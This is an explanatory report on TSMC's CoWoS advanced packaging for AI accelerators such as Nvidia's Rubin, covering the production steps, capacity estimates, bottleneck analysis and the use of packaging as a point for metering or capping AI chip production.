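# Advanced Chip Packaging as a Monitoring Point for AI Chips

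## How packaging turns processors and memory into an AI chip

Packaging is the stage of semiconductor manufacturing that turns bare pieces of silicon, or dies, into parts that an electronics factory can solder to a circuit board. For most of the industry's history, it was cheap, labour-intensive work. A firm sealed a die in metal, glass or plastic to prevent corrosion and added electrical contacts. Advanced packaging joins several dies inside one enclosure, with wiring fine enough to carry data between them faster than a circuit board can.

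Most leading AI accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for training and running AI models, now depend on this technique. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of this packaging, using a family of processes called CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate). Because so much AI hardware passes through so few plants, packaging is a candidate monitoring point, where inspectors under an international agreement could count AI chips or governments could limit how many are produced. How well that would work depends on what happens in the plants, which parts arrive and leave, and which firm holds them at each stage.

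### From design to data centre

*Advanced Packaging and the Future of Moore's Law*, an explainer by Sujai Shivakumar and Christopher Borges for the Washington think tank CSIS, divides chipmaking into design, fabrication, and a "post-fab" stage of assembly, test and packaging. An AI accelerator also needs a second production line for its memory, and several more steps before it can be used. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which began shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026, is a good chip to follow through these steps.

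Nvidia designs Rubin and TSMC fabricates it. The logic die is the part of the chip that calculates. TSMC prints its circuits on a silicon wafer, then cuts out the die. The lithography scanner that prints the circuits can expose only a limited area in one shot. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a paper by TSMC engineers, gives that area as 25.52 by 32.52 millimetres, or about 830 square millimetres. Engineers call this area one reticle, and it limits the size of an ordinary die. Nvidia wanted more silicon than that, so each Rubin GPU has two logic dies, each roughly one reticle in size.

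Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the two GPU dies. Together they hold 288 gigabytes and deliver up to 22 terabytes per second, according to Wccftech's *Nvidia Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. The package may also include two smaller dies for input and output. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* lists them, but it also gives a memory bandwidth of roughly 13 terabytes per second, far below the newer figure, so it may describe an earlier plan. Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, also has two GPU dies and eight stacks of HBM, though of an older type, according to Uko (2026), *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*.

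The memory comes from other companies, chiefly SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. An HBM stack consists of four to sixteen memory dies on top of a base die, with copper columns running vertically through the silicon. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes a laboratory process for stacking memory on logic, though commercial memory makers use different dimensions. The researchers plated copper pillars 20 micrometres wide onto a memory wafer, spaced 40 micrometres apart centre to centre, and tipped them with solder. They fixed the wafer to a temporary carrier, ground it down to a thickness of 50 micrometres, and plated matching pads on its back. After cutting the wafer into dies, they used heat and pressure to stack the dies on a logic wafer. The finished joints are hidden, as they are in commercial stacks, so the researchers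 X-rayed them for solder that had failed to wet its pad, voids, and bumps out of line with their pads.

The packaging line then combines logic dies and HBM stacks with a base to form a package, a single unit ready to mount on a board. The package is then tested, and Uko reports that the Taiwanese firm King Yuan Electronics (KYEC) does nearly all of this testing for Nvidia.

System builders then assemble the racks. ASUS (2026), one of several firms that do this for Nvidia, describes checking each server node, stress-testing the whole rack, and running it powered up for a time before shipment. The standard rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 CPUs. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that by November 2026 such racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud.

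Nvidia vice president Ian Buck announced on 1 December 2026 that shipments had passed 1,000 racks a month. In *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, written for the Korean outlet iNews24, 박 (2026) converts this into 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 HBM stacks a month, assuming every rack is an NVL72.

### Why the memory has to sit beside the logic

A logic die is idle while it waits for data. Accelerators perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and Hu and colleagues treat the data rate between logic and memory, along with processing speed, as a key limit on these chips. At 22 terabytes per second, the Rubin GPU could read its entire 288 gigabytes of memory in about 13 milliseconds.

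A designer can raise bandwidth by making each connection faster or by adding connections, and HBM relies heavily on adding connections. Each stack of HBM4, the generation used in Rubin, has a 2,048-bit interface, so eight stacks need 16,384 data connections, each carrying nearly 11 gigabits per second. The stacks also need power, ground and control lines.

An ordinary circuit board has no room for so many connections. Chipmakers attach packages to a board with solder balls spaced 500 to 1,000 micrometres apart from centre to centre, according to *HexaMesh* (2022), a paper on arranging multiple dies in one package. At 500 micrometres, each ball occupies 0.25 square millimetres, so the 2,048 data lines of a single HBM4 stack would take up 512 square millimetres. Eight stacks would need about 4,100 square millimetres, roughly two and a half times the combined area of Rubin's two logic dies.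 Micro-bumps, the tiny solder joints inside an advanced package, sit 30 to 60 micrometres apart. At 40 micrometres, the same 2,048 connections fit into a little over 3 square millimetres.

As an intermediate option, dies can share a package substrate, the small multilayer board at the base of a package, through solder joints called C4 bumps spaced 150 to 200 micrometres apart. According to *HexaMesh*, such links have up to 44 times the bandwidth of links between separate packages. That figure equals (1,000/150)², so it appears to be a ratio of how many contacts fit in a given area rather than a measurement of working hardware. It still illustrates the benefit of finer spacing, since halving the spacing quadruples the number of contacts.

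The wires between the contacts have to shrink as well. *Occamy* (2025) gives a rare public description of this wiring, in a research processor with two HBM stacks. The wires between logic and memory are 2.5 micrometres wide and repeat every 4.1 micrometres, which gives more than 240 wires per millimetre on each layer. All are shorter than 4.9 millimetres. Even at this density, the wiring fills almost all the available space in the regions that serve the memory. The processor uses HBM2E, whose interface is half as wide as HBM4's.

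The length of the wires matters as well as their number. A designer could spread a package's contacts over a larger area of board, but the wires would then be longer, and long wires use more energy per bit and distort fast signals. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging* (Hou, Lee et al., 2023), another paper by TSMC engineers, gives bandwidth and energy per bit as the reasons for placing an extra layer between the dies and the substrate. This layer, the interposer, is a thin sheet of fine wiring on which logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side. Engineers call this arrangement 2.5D packaging. The dies are not stacked on one another as in a true 3D chip, and the interposer has no working circuits of its own.

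### Inside a CoWoS line

The name CoWoS follows the order of assembly. Manufacturers attach chips to a wafer of interposers, then cut the wafer and attach the pieces to substrates. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the clearest public description of the production line. It covers CoWoS-S, the variant with a one-piece silicon interposer, and its outline matches the TSMC papers.

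**Interposer manufacture.** Etching tools cut deep, narrow holes partway through a blank silicon wafer, and other tools line the holes with insulation and fill them with copper. These copper columns, called through-silicon vias, will later carry power and signals up from the underside. The plant then builds several layers of flat copper wiring on top of them and plates small copper pillars with solder tips where the dies will attach. TSMC also embeds capacitors in the silicon to steady the power supply. The finished wafer resembles an ordinary chip wafer but has no transistors, which is why Patel and colleagues reject the common description of it as a 65-nanometre product.

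The main difficulty at this step is the size of the interposer. An interposer for an AI accelerator is larger than one reticle, so the scanner has to print it in several exposures and join the patterns at the seams. TSMC has stitched together patterns from four masks to reach about 2,500 square millimetres. Hu and colleagues warn that beyond that size, extra exposures slow production badly and errors at the seams become hard to control. Larger interposers also have more defects, and each reject costs more because fewer interposers fit on a wafer.

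TSMC makes interposers in its own wafer fabs. Outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) companies package and test chips that other firms make, and in 2023 Patel and colleagues wrote that OSAT companies such as ASE and Amkor had to buy silicon interposers or bridges from a foundry like Taiwan's UMC. Nvidia has since been paying for OSAT companies to add interposer capacity. According to dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA To Expand Global Manufacturing Capacity To Meet AI Demand* (2026), Amkor will more than quadruple its interposer wafer capacity in South Korea by the end of 2028. Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026) lists interposer wafer fabrication among the lines that Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), a Taiwanese OSAT company, will add for Nvidia. Neither report specifies that the interposers will be silicon, and some interposers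 are mostly polymer, so these plans may not fully replicate TSMC's process.

**Placing and bonding the dies.** The plant now combines interposer wafers, logic dies and HBM stacks. It accepts only known-good dies, meaning dies that have already passed electrical tests. A package like Rubin's contains at least ten large components. If each had a 90 per cent chance of working and nobody tested them beforehand, only about 35 per cent of packages would have ten working components (0.9¹⁰). One bad memory stack would waste two good logic dies and seven good stacks.

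A machine coats the interposer's landing sites with flux, a chemical that helps solder flow. A flip-chip bonder then sets each die face down on its pillars. The loaded wafer goes through an oven, where the solder melts and sets, and the plant washes away the leftover flux. A joint can fail here for the same reasons as inside an HBM stack: poor wetting, voids or misalignment. Warping is another risk because logic dies and memory stacks bend differently as they heat up. Hou and colleagues list the complex warping of the top dies among the hardest problems in 2.5D packaging.

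**Filling and moulding.** Resin flows into the narrow gap between the dies and the interposer to protect the micro-bumps from mechanical stress, and a second bake hardens it. More resin then covers the dies, and a polishing tool removes the excess to leave a flat surface. After this step, the dies can no longer go back to stock separately. The wafer now looks like a smooth disc with rectangles of silicon visible in the resin.

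**Thinning, bumping and cutting.** The copper columns in the interposer stop short of its underside, so the plant turns the wafer over and grinds the silicon down to about 100 micrometres to expose their ends. Patel and colleagues note that the dies and resin on the other face can be stiff enough to hold the thinned wafer without a separate carrier. A patent claim on USPTO.report describes the same sequence, with an optional carrier. The plant then adds C4 bumps to the exposed face and saws the wafer into individual modules, each with its full set of logic and memory.

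TSMC specialises in these wafer-level steps, but other firms have long known how to do them. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2016) described SPIL's own chip-on-wafer flows, including one in which SPIL ground and etched away all of the interposer's silicon and kept only the wiring.

**Attachment to the substrate.** The C4 bumps on the underside of each module are soldered to a package substrate, which spreads the dense connections out to the wider spacing of a circuit board.

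Specialist companies make the substrates, and Nvidia's suppliers include Ibiden in Japan, Unimicron and Kinsus in Taiwan, and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. The plant fills the gap under the module with resin again and adds a metal lid or a stiffening ring. Silicon and the organic substrate expand at different rates when they warm up, which strains the outermost joints of a large module. If the finished package is not flat enough, it will not solder properly to a circuit board.

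It is harder to establish which firm does this step. A cut module is compact and can travel, and joining modules to substrates is close to the traditional business of OSAT companies, so this is the natural point for TSMC to hand work over. TSMC does not say in its public description of CoWoS which steps it passes on. Nvidia's own arrangements are better documented, and Trend's list for SPIL includes bumping, assembly and testing as well as interposers. If modules move from one company's building to another's, inspectors would see modules at the first gate and packages at the second, and their records would have to match.

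**Final test** sorts finished packages into working accelerators and rejects. KYEC's share of Nvidia's work makes this step unusually concentrated too, though the firm is preparing to test in the United States and Singapore from 2027. The trials that qualify a new design are much harsher than production tests. In such trials, Hu and colleagues put sample packages through 1,500 swings between minus 40 and 125 degrees Celsius and 1,500 hours at 150 degrees, and saw no significant change in electrical resistance. The samples were test structures, and the engineers were assessing their employer's product.

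Yield, the share of units that pass, appears to be high. Chen (2026) reported yields above 98 per cent in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, an article for the trade publication DIGITIMES. Even if nothing else went wrong, packages with ten components would reach a 98 per cent yield only if each placement succeeded about 99.8 per cent of the time. If Rubin's yield were exactly 98 per cent, making 72,000 good packages a month would still leave about 1,500 bad ones, containing some 3,000 logic dies and 12,000 HBM stacks that a count of finished chips would miss.

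### Three kinds of interposer

TSMC sells CoWoS in three variants, and the interposer is what separates them. The details in the table come from TSMC's *CoWoS* page.

| Variant | Interposer | Finest wiring | Size | Volume production since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | One piece of silicon | Below 1 micrometre | Up to 3.3 reticles (about 2,700 mm²) | 2012 |
| CoWoS-R | Polymer with copper wiring | 2-micrometre lines and gaps | Suitable above 3.3 reticles | 2023 |
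| CoWoS-L | Moulded resin and copper wiring, with small silicon bridges inside | Below 1 micrometre, in the bridges | First product at 3.5 reticles | 2024 |

CoWoS-R avoids the cost of a large silicon interposer but has less dense wiring, a trade-off that SemiWiki, an industry site, also describes. Its polymer is somewhat flexible, which relieves the strain between the dies and the substrate.

CoWoS-L is a compromise between the other two. Fine wiring matters mostly along the borders between neighbouring dies, so TSMC puts silicon only there. Hu and colleagues describe a process in which the plant first builds copper columns on a carrier wafer, sets small, pre-tested silicon bridges among them, fills the gaps with moulding compound, and adds a layer of copper wiring on top. The remaining steps resemble those for CoWoS-S. The plant attaches the dies, applies resin, adds more wiring and bumps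 to the underside, and mounts the assembly on the substrate. A small bridge is far less likely to contain a defect than a silicon sheet of 2,500 square millimetres, and the method needs no stitching.

Rubin uses CoWoS-L, according to *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* from WhatPSU, a minor hardware site. The claim is plausible because TSMC's silicon interposer for two logic dies, one smaller die and eight HBM stacks already measured about 2,600 square millimetres, near the top of the CoWoS-S size range.

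The shift to CoWoS-L complicates counting chips by counting silicon. TSMC notes that the same bridge design can go into several products, so a count of bridges would not show which accelerators contain them. Packages are also growing. TSMC's 2024 annual report describes a 5.5-reticle version in development, and Hou and colleagues have built mechanical samples with six logic dies and twelve HBM stacks. Such a package would have three times as many logic dies as a Rubin GPU but would still count as one unit.

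### Metering and capping

A monitoring point is a production step where someone other than the manufacturer records what enters and leaves, and governments treat the record as evidence of how many AI chips exist. Any stage of the chain could serve in principle, but most have drawbacks. A logic wafer fab also makes processors for other purposes, and an HBM stack leaving a memory plant could go into many different products. By the time racks are being built, the chips have spread among several system builders in several countries. Packaging, by contrast, joins a specific set of logic dies and memory stacks into one object that is hard to take apart, and it happens in comparatively few buildings.

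Not every package from a CoWoS line is an AI accelerator. The first customer product in TSMC's chronicle of the process was a Xilinx programmable chip from 2012, and later entries include networking chips and a Fujitsu supercomputer processor. An inspector would therefore need to identify the packages as well as count them. Some AI chips also never go through CoWoS.

Metering means measuring the flow of packages without restricting it. TSMC might report that 72,000 Rubin packages passed final test in a month, and inspectors would check that number against deliveries of HBM and logic dies. The plant would still be free to make 100,000 the next month. A capping agreement would set a limit, either on output, such as 50,000 of these packages a month, or on the equipment and floor space that could produce them.

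Enforcing a cap on output requires counting packages, but the count is useful even without a cap. A manufacturer whose output is only counted loses little by reporting honestly, apart from some commercial secrecy. Under a cap, each uncounted package is an extra sale, so the manufacturer would have a much stronger incentive to evade the count.

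## How much packaging capacity exists and whether it still limits supply

The industry measures packaging capacity by the number of interposer wafers a line can process per month. TSMC does not publish this number for CoWoS, so outsiders rely on estimates. Monitoring also depends on whether packaging limits the supply of AI chips, because an observer can learn much more from the capacity of a full line than from that of a line waiting for parts.

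### Estimates of TSMC's capacity

Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a year-end series of packaging capacity from figures by SemiWiki and the market-research firm TrendForce. In that series, capacity rises from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly a fivefold increase between the midpoints.

For 2026 and later, the numbers come mostly from the trade press, often secondhand or thirdhand. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* repeats industry estimates cited by TrendForce. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) takes its range from a report in Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) summarizes an article from the Taiwanese site TechNews. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in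 2027*, reports what she calls market chatter.

| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | Over 106,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2027 | 227,000 (target) | Tom's Hardware |
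| 2028 | 260,000 (plan) | AsiaAI.FYI |

Some of the spread may arise because a figure "for 2026" could mean either the rate in December or the average over the year, which differ widely when capacity grows this fast. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, the average for the year would be 100,000. The 106,000 and the 130,000 in the table could therefore describe the same expansion.

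Some figures also describe equipment that TSMC only plans to install, and those plans change quickly. Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said that by July 2026 the company expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had first estimated. Similar estimates do not necessarily confirm one another, because several of them come through the same few Taiwanese newspapers and research firms.

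The estimates for OSAT companies are harder to reconcile. TrendForce expects these firms to add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026, which would bring the whole industry close to 200,000. 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* reports a DIGITIMES forecast that ASE (including SPIL) will reach 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027, and Amkor 20,000. DIGITIMES expects demand for their CoWoS-like packaging to be 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level, which implies only about 85,000 wafers in all of 2026, or 7,000 a month.

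Both could be right if the OSAT companies were still installing most of the new capacity in 2026. TrendForce's figure might also include partial work, such as mounting TSMC's modules on substrates. In that case, adding the OSAT figure to TSMC's would count some packages twice.

In May 2026 TSMC forecast that its CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to a Reuters report that TrendForce cites. Five years of growth at 80 per cent multiplies capacity by about 19. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, the forecast implies that it was below about 10,600 in 2022, which is roughly consistent with 13,000–16,000 at the end of 2023.

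Revenue gives a looser check on the capacity estimates. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a summary and transcript of TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, puts advanced packaging at slightly over 10 per cent of revenue in 2025 and in the low teens in 2026. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* reports the company's later forecast for total revenue growth in 2026. If packaging's share rose from 10.5 to 12 per cent, packaging revenue would grow by about 65 per cent. The capacity estimates imply that average CoWoS capacity grew by about 85 per cent over the same period. The two rates need not match, because TSMC's packaging revenue includes other processes and prices change. The capacity estimates look plausible, if perhaps a little high.

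Wafers per month may not remain a good measure of packaging capacity, because TSMC is developing a process called CoPoS (Chip on Panel on Substrate) that replaces the round wafer with a large panel. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full-scale production for an Nvidia platform in 2028 or 2029. By then, a wafer count could leave out a growing part of TSMC's packaging.

### Packaging as the bottleneck, 2023–2025

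A bottleneck is the production step that currently limits total output. A Rubin GPU needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so a simple formula for the number of finished GPUs in a month is:

output = min(P, D/2, H/8, S, T)

Here P is the number of packages the lines can assemble, D is the supply of good logic dies, H is the supply of HBM stacks, S is the supply of substrates, and T is the number of packages that testers can check. The smallest term sets the total, so expanding any other step adds nothing until the smallest one catches up.

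The best evidence that P was among the smallest terms in 2025 comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of CoWoS and HBM supply but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. A chip designer short of logic wafers could, in principle, have outbid makers of other products for some of the remaining 88 per cent, but little CoWoS capacity was left to bid for. Doubling AI chip output would have required moving another eighth of advanced wafers to AI and almost doubling the number of packaging lines.

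The evidence of a shortage is stronger for packaging than for memory. Epoch AI compared CoWoS use with an estimate of what TSMC's lines could process, so a share above 90 per cent means that the lines were nearly full. For memory, it compared HBM purchases with the dollar value of the HBM market. AI chip designers would dominate that market even if memory were plentiful, because few other products use HBM. Epoch AI concludes that both CoWoS and HBM held back production in 2025, but its figures cannot show which was scarcer.

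The main evidence that packaging limited supply in 2023 and 2024 is how fast TSMC expanded. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges imply that CoWoS capacity grew 2.6-fold during 2024 and almost 90 per cent during 2025, and the lines were still nearly full. TSMC would have had little reason to build that fast if its lines were idle. But companies also build for demand they expect in later years, so rapid expansion is weaker evidence than full lines.

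### Is it still the bottleneck in late 2026?

In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave the clearest statement that packaging still limited supply. He told analysts that "our packaging capacity is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to the transcript of TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He was answering a question about EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel. He welcomed it, arguing that TSMC could sell more wafers if Intel packaged some of the chips.

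That argument makes sense only if TSMC could supply more wafers than it could package, at least for some customers. But on the same call, an analyst suggested that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below, TSMC's most advanced processes, exceeded supply by 30 to 50 per cent. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". He also had a commercial reason to present a competitor's product as a relief, because the analysts were asking whether Intel might take business from TSMC.

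On the next call, on 15 October, chief financial officer Wendell Huang said that demand for CoWoS was still strong and that TSMC would ensure enough capacity to meet it, Focus Taiwan reported. An analyst then asked whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel's EMIB-T and could not get enough of it. Wei replied "yes, we will be", according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. Intel was preparing for customer products launching in 2027, so Wei seems to have expected TSMC to have some spare packaging capacity by then.

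TSMC was expanding its plans for wafer capacity. It announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028, according to the partial Chinese transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. Wei said TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target. He also said the overall gap between AI supply and demand was still large, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產*.

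In June, the investors behind TrendForce's report expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to shrink from about 20 per cent to about 10 per cent by the end of 2026. TrendForce itself expected the severe shortage of 2.5D packaging to start easing by 2027. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still found all three in short supply. After TSMC published its October revenue, JPMorgan said the shortage of leading-edge wafers was still widening, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電第4季營收預估538億美元 維持3,300元目標價及20倍本益比*.

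DIGITIMES forecasts that customers will want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC in 2027, or about 180,000 a month. If TSMC's capacity climbs steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to between 200,000 and 227,000 at the end of 2027, it would average 165,000 to 178,500 over the year. The shortfall would be roughly 1 to 8 per cent, which is well within the error of the estimates.

Any estimate of the gap between supply and demand also depends on what customers say they need. Wei said he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is aggressive about growth. So estimates that add up customers' requests are likely to overstate shortages of both packaging and wafers.

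AsiaAI.FYI is more pessimistic and advises chip designers to assume that packaging will remain a significant bottleneck until at least 2028. DIGITIMES also describes TSMC's CoWoS lines as full and expects some work to go to ASE and Amkor. But the orders it names are for AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, which are server processors rather than accelerators. Cost is also part of the reason for outsourcing this work, since these processors need good connections between dies but the most expensive packaging would cost too much.

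Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by as much as 20 per cent, though TSMC had not confirmed it. The reported increase for advanced wafers was smaller, at 5 to 10 per cent, but customers wanting more than their original allocation might face increases of up to 25 per cent. Whether packaging or wafer prices would rise more therefore depends on which wafer price is used, and the price of extra wafers is the better guide to scarcity.

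TSMC's prices are a poor signal of scarcity because, when capacity is short, the company mostly allocates it among customers instead of raising prices. Wei said on a call in July that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. A 20 per cent increase might reflect scarcity, but it might also cover higher costs, and Wei complained on the same call that TSMC was paying inflated prices for tools.

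Packaging equipment now takes longer to arrive. Tom's Hardware put delivery times at up to eight months, compared with three to six months previously, and Chen's July article gave at least seven to nine. To get tools on time, TSMC reportedly placed its 2026 orders at existing prices without pressing for its usual discounts. In July, Huang foresaw no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion plans, but in October he acknowledged that tool supply was tight.

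Even so, packaging can probably expand faster than wafer production. The Tainan fab that TSMC announced in October 2026 will take more than a year to reach volume production, even if all goes well. A packaging line also needs a building and installation time, but tools that arrive within nine months could be in use well before that fab is producing at volume. Packaging is also cheaper to build. TSMC planned to spend $60–64 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, with 70 to 80 per cent going to advanced wafer processes and 10 to 20 per cent, or roughly $6–13 billion, shared among packaging, testing, mask making and other items. If money and tools are available, a packaging shortage should end sooner than a wafer shortage that began at the same time.

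Testing is a newer constraint. Tom's Hardware reported that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, the previous Nvidia generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Wei confirmed in July that testers were in short supply and that TSMC was spending more on them. Assembled packages must pass testing before they ship, so a tester shortage can limit accelerator supply even when CoWoS lines have spare capacity.

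The evidence on memory and substrates is thinner. Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin, when TSMC's was 67.7 per cent. That margin suggests buyers are competing for memory, though it covers more than HBM. In a question on the October call, Citigroup analyst Laura Chen listed HBM and ABF (the insulating film in high-end package substrates) with advanced packaging among the possible limits on AI chip supply, but this does not establish how short any of them is.

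The evidence supports Wei's claim that packaging limited some customers in mid-2026, but it was no longer the only step doing so. The packaging shortage appears to be shrinking while the wafer shortage grows. Leading-edge wafers, or possibly memory, will more likely than not limit total AI chip supply in 2027. Confidence in this forecast is modest because TSMC moves spending to whatever is short at the time. Wei said in July that "sometimes it's in the frontend [wafer production], sometimes it's in the backend [packaging]".

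### Bottleneck and chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step that only a few firms or places can perform, whether or not it currently limits output. Testing is a bottleneck because testers are in short supply, but it would be a chokepoint only if few firms could do it. CoWoS has been both, and it can stop being a bottleneck within a year or two, as new tools arrive, while remaining a chokepoint for much longer.

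The forecasts for 2027 support this. The rough comparison above, of DIGITIMES's demand forecast with other sources' capacity estimates, suggests that TSMC will be only slightly short of CoWoS capacity that year. DIGITIMES still expects TSMC to package 85.8 per cent of the 26 million high-end cloud AI accelerators that ship. Wei also claimed in October that no other company was producing packages at five times the reticle size, about 4,150 square millimetres. He was promoting his own product, but larger packages do make it harder for competitors to catch up.

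Inspectors need packaging to be a chokepoint so that they have few places to visit. If it is also a bottleneck, they can tell from the capacity of the packaging lines how many chips the industry is making, and limiting the lines immediately reduces that number.

### What remains when another step is scarcer

Suppose that TSMC's lines can assemble 100,000 Rubin packages a month and that enough logic dies and other parts arrive for 120,000. The lines would run at full capacity, so an observer who knew that capacity would know the output, at least roughly, without entering the plant. A cap of 80,000 packages a month would cut production by a fifth in the first month.

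If TSMC then expands the lines to 150,000 packages while the supply of dies stays the same, output rises only to 120,000. An observer who still treats capacity as output would overestimate production by a quarter. A cap of 130,000 would have no effect, even though it is well below what the lines can do. A cap of 80,000 would still limit production, now cutting it by a third.

A packaging cap can still limit chip output when wafers are the bottleneck, but only if governments set it below the output that wafers allow. A freeze on packaging capacity might have no effect at first and then limit output as new fabs open. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add 117,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times its historical yearly average.

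Counting packages inside the plant remains accurate even when the lines are half empty, because every accelerator that uses CoWoS still has to go through them. Outside estimates based on figures like those in the table above become weaker, because with spare capacity the figures give only an upper limit on output. An agreement would then depend more on inspectors or on TSMC's own records.

Even when packaging lines are full, their capacity indicates total output across all products, not the number of accelerators. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that the bank Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors that run AI agents to raise AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027 and reduce Nvidia's share. TSMC told analysts in July that it was working with customers to balance its wafer supply between general-purpose processors and accelerators.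 An observer who knew only the lines' capacity could mistake a shift in that balance for a change in AI chip production.

The bottleneck also determines where spare parts accumulate. When packaging is scarce, logic dies and memory stacks can pile up waiting to be packaged. A manufacturer that had a secret packaging line, or that had left the agreement, could quickly turn them into accelerators. When dies are scarce, fewer parts pile up, but some packaging equipment sits idle. A secret line would then be of little use unless its owner could also divert dies from other products.

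A long packaging shortage also weakens the chokepoint because it gives chip designers a reason to pay other firms to learn the work and gives TSMC a reason to share it. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make silicon interposers for CoWoS in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract, with production due to ramp up in the first half of 2028. The same pressure led Wei to welcome Intel in July. TSMC's customers therefore have the strongest reason to build up alternatives when a cap on its lines would be most restrictive.

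## Estimating AI chip output from packaging figures

Analysts outside TSMC can estimate how many AI chips it packages because a wafer of interposers of a given size produces a fairly predictable number of packages. The formula is short:

chips shipped in month *t* = *W* × *N* × *Y*

*W* is the number of wafers the lines processed in month *t* − *L*, where *L* is the delay between packaging and shipment. *N* is the number of packages that fit on one wafer, and *Y* is the yield, the share of packages that work. If a line processes 10,000 wafers in March with 16 packages on each, and 95 per cent of the packages work, it makes 152,000 working accelerators. With a two-month delay, they ship in May.

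Outsiders have to estimate both *W* and *N*. When the packaging lines are full, they can use the lines' capacity for *W*. To estimate *N*, they have to work out whose chips were on the wafers, because customers' packages differ in size.

### Epoch AI's study of 2025

Epoch AI used the formula in reverse. It started with estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold in 2025, calculated how much HBM and how many CoWoS wafers and 3- to 5-nanometre logic wafers those chips needed, and compared each amount with the world's supply.

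The comparison has to allow for production time. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes a chip's logic dies about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it about eight weeks before. Chips shipped in 2025 therefore used logic wafers made from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and packaging capacity from about November 2024 onwards.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of each component differently. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, then scales up because TSMC has only about 90 per cent of the market. This gives 3.2–3.5 million wafers. It measures HBM in dollars, using market estimates from the memory maker Micron, and gets about $31.6 billion. For CoWoS, it interpolates linearly between the year-end capacity estimates and adds up the monthly figures, which gives 580,000–625,000 wafers.

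These adjustments make a large difference while capacity is growing quickly. The midpoints of Epoch AI's capacity ranges add up to about 597,000 wafers for the twelve months from November 2024 and about 661,000 for calendar year 2025. Multiplying the December 2025 monthly rate by twelve gives 840,000, which overstates the first total by 40 per cent.

Sales figures also miss chips that a company has made but not yet sold. Epoch AI corrects for this by converting changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories from dollars into chips, using the estimated cost of each chip's parts. It assumes that half of the unfinished chips are bare logic dies and the other half are already packaged. It makes no such correction for Google and Amazon, which mostly use their own chips, and says this probably understates their consumption slightly.

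Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each input a low, a most likely and a high value, picks a value at random for each, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The published figure is the median, with a range that covers 90 per cent of the results. Because the simulation picks each input independently, errors tend to cancel out. If the real errors push the result in the same direction, the range is too narrow.

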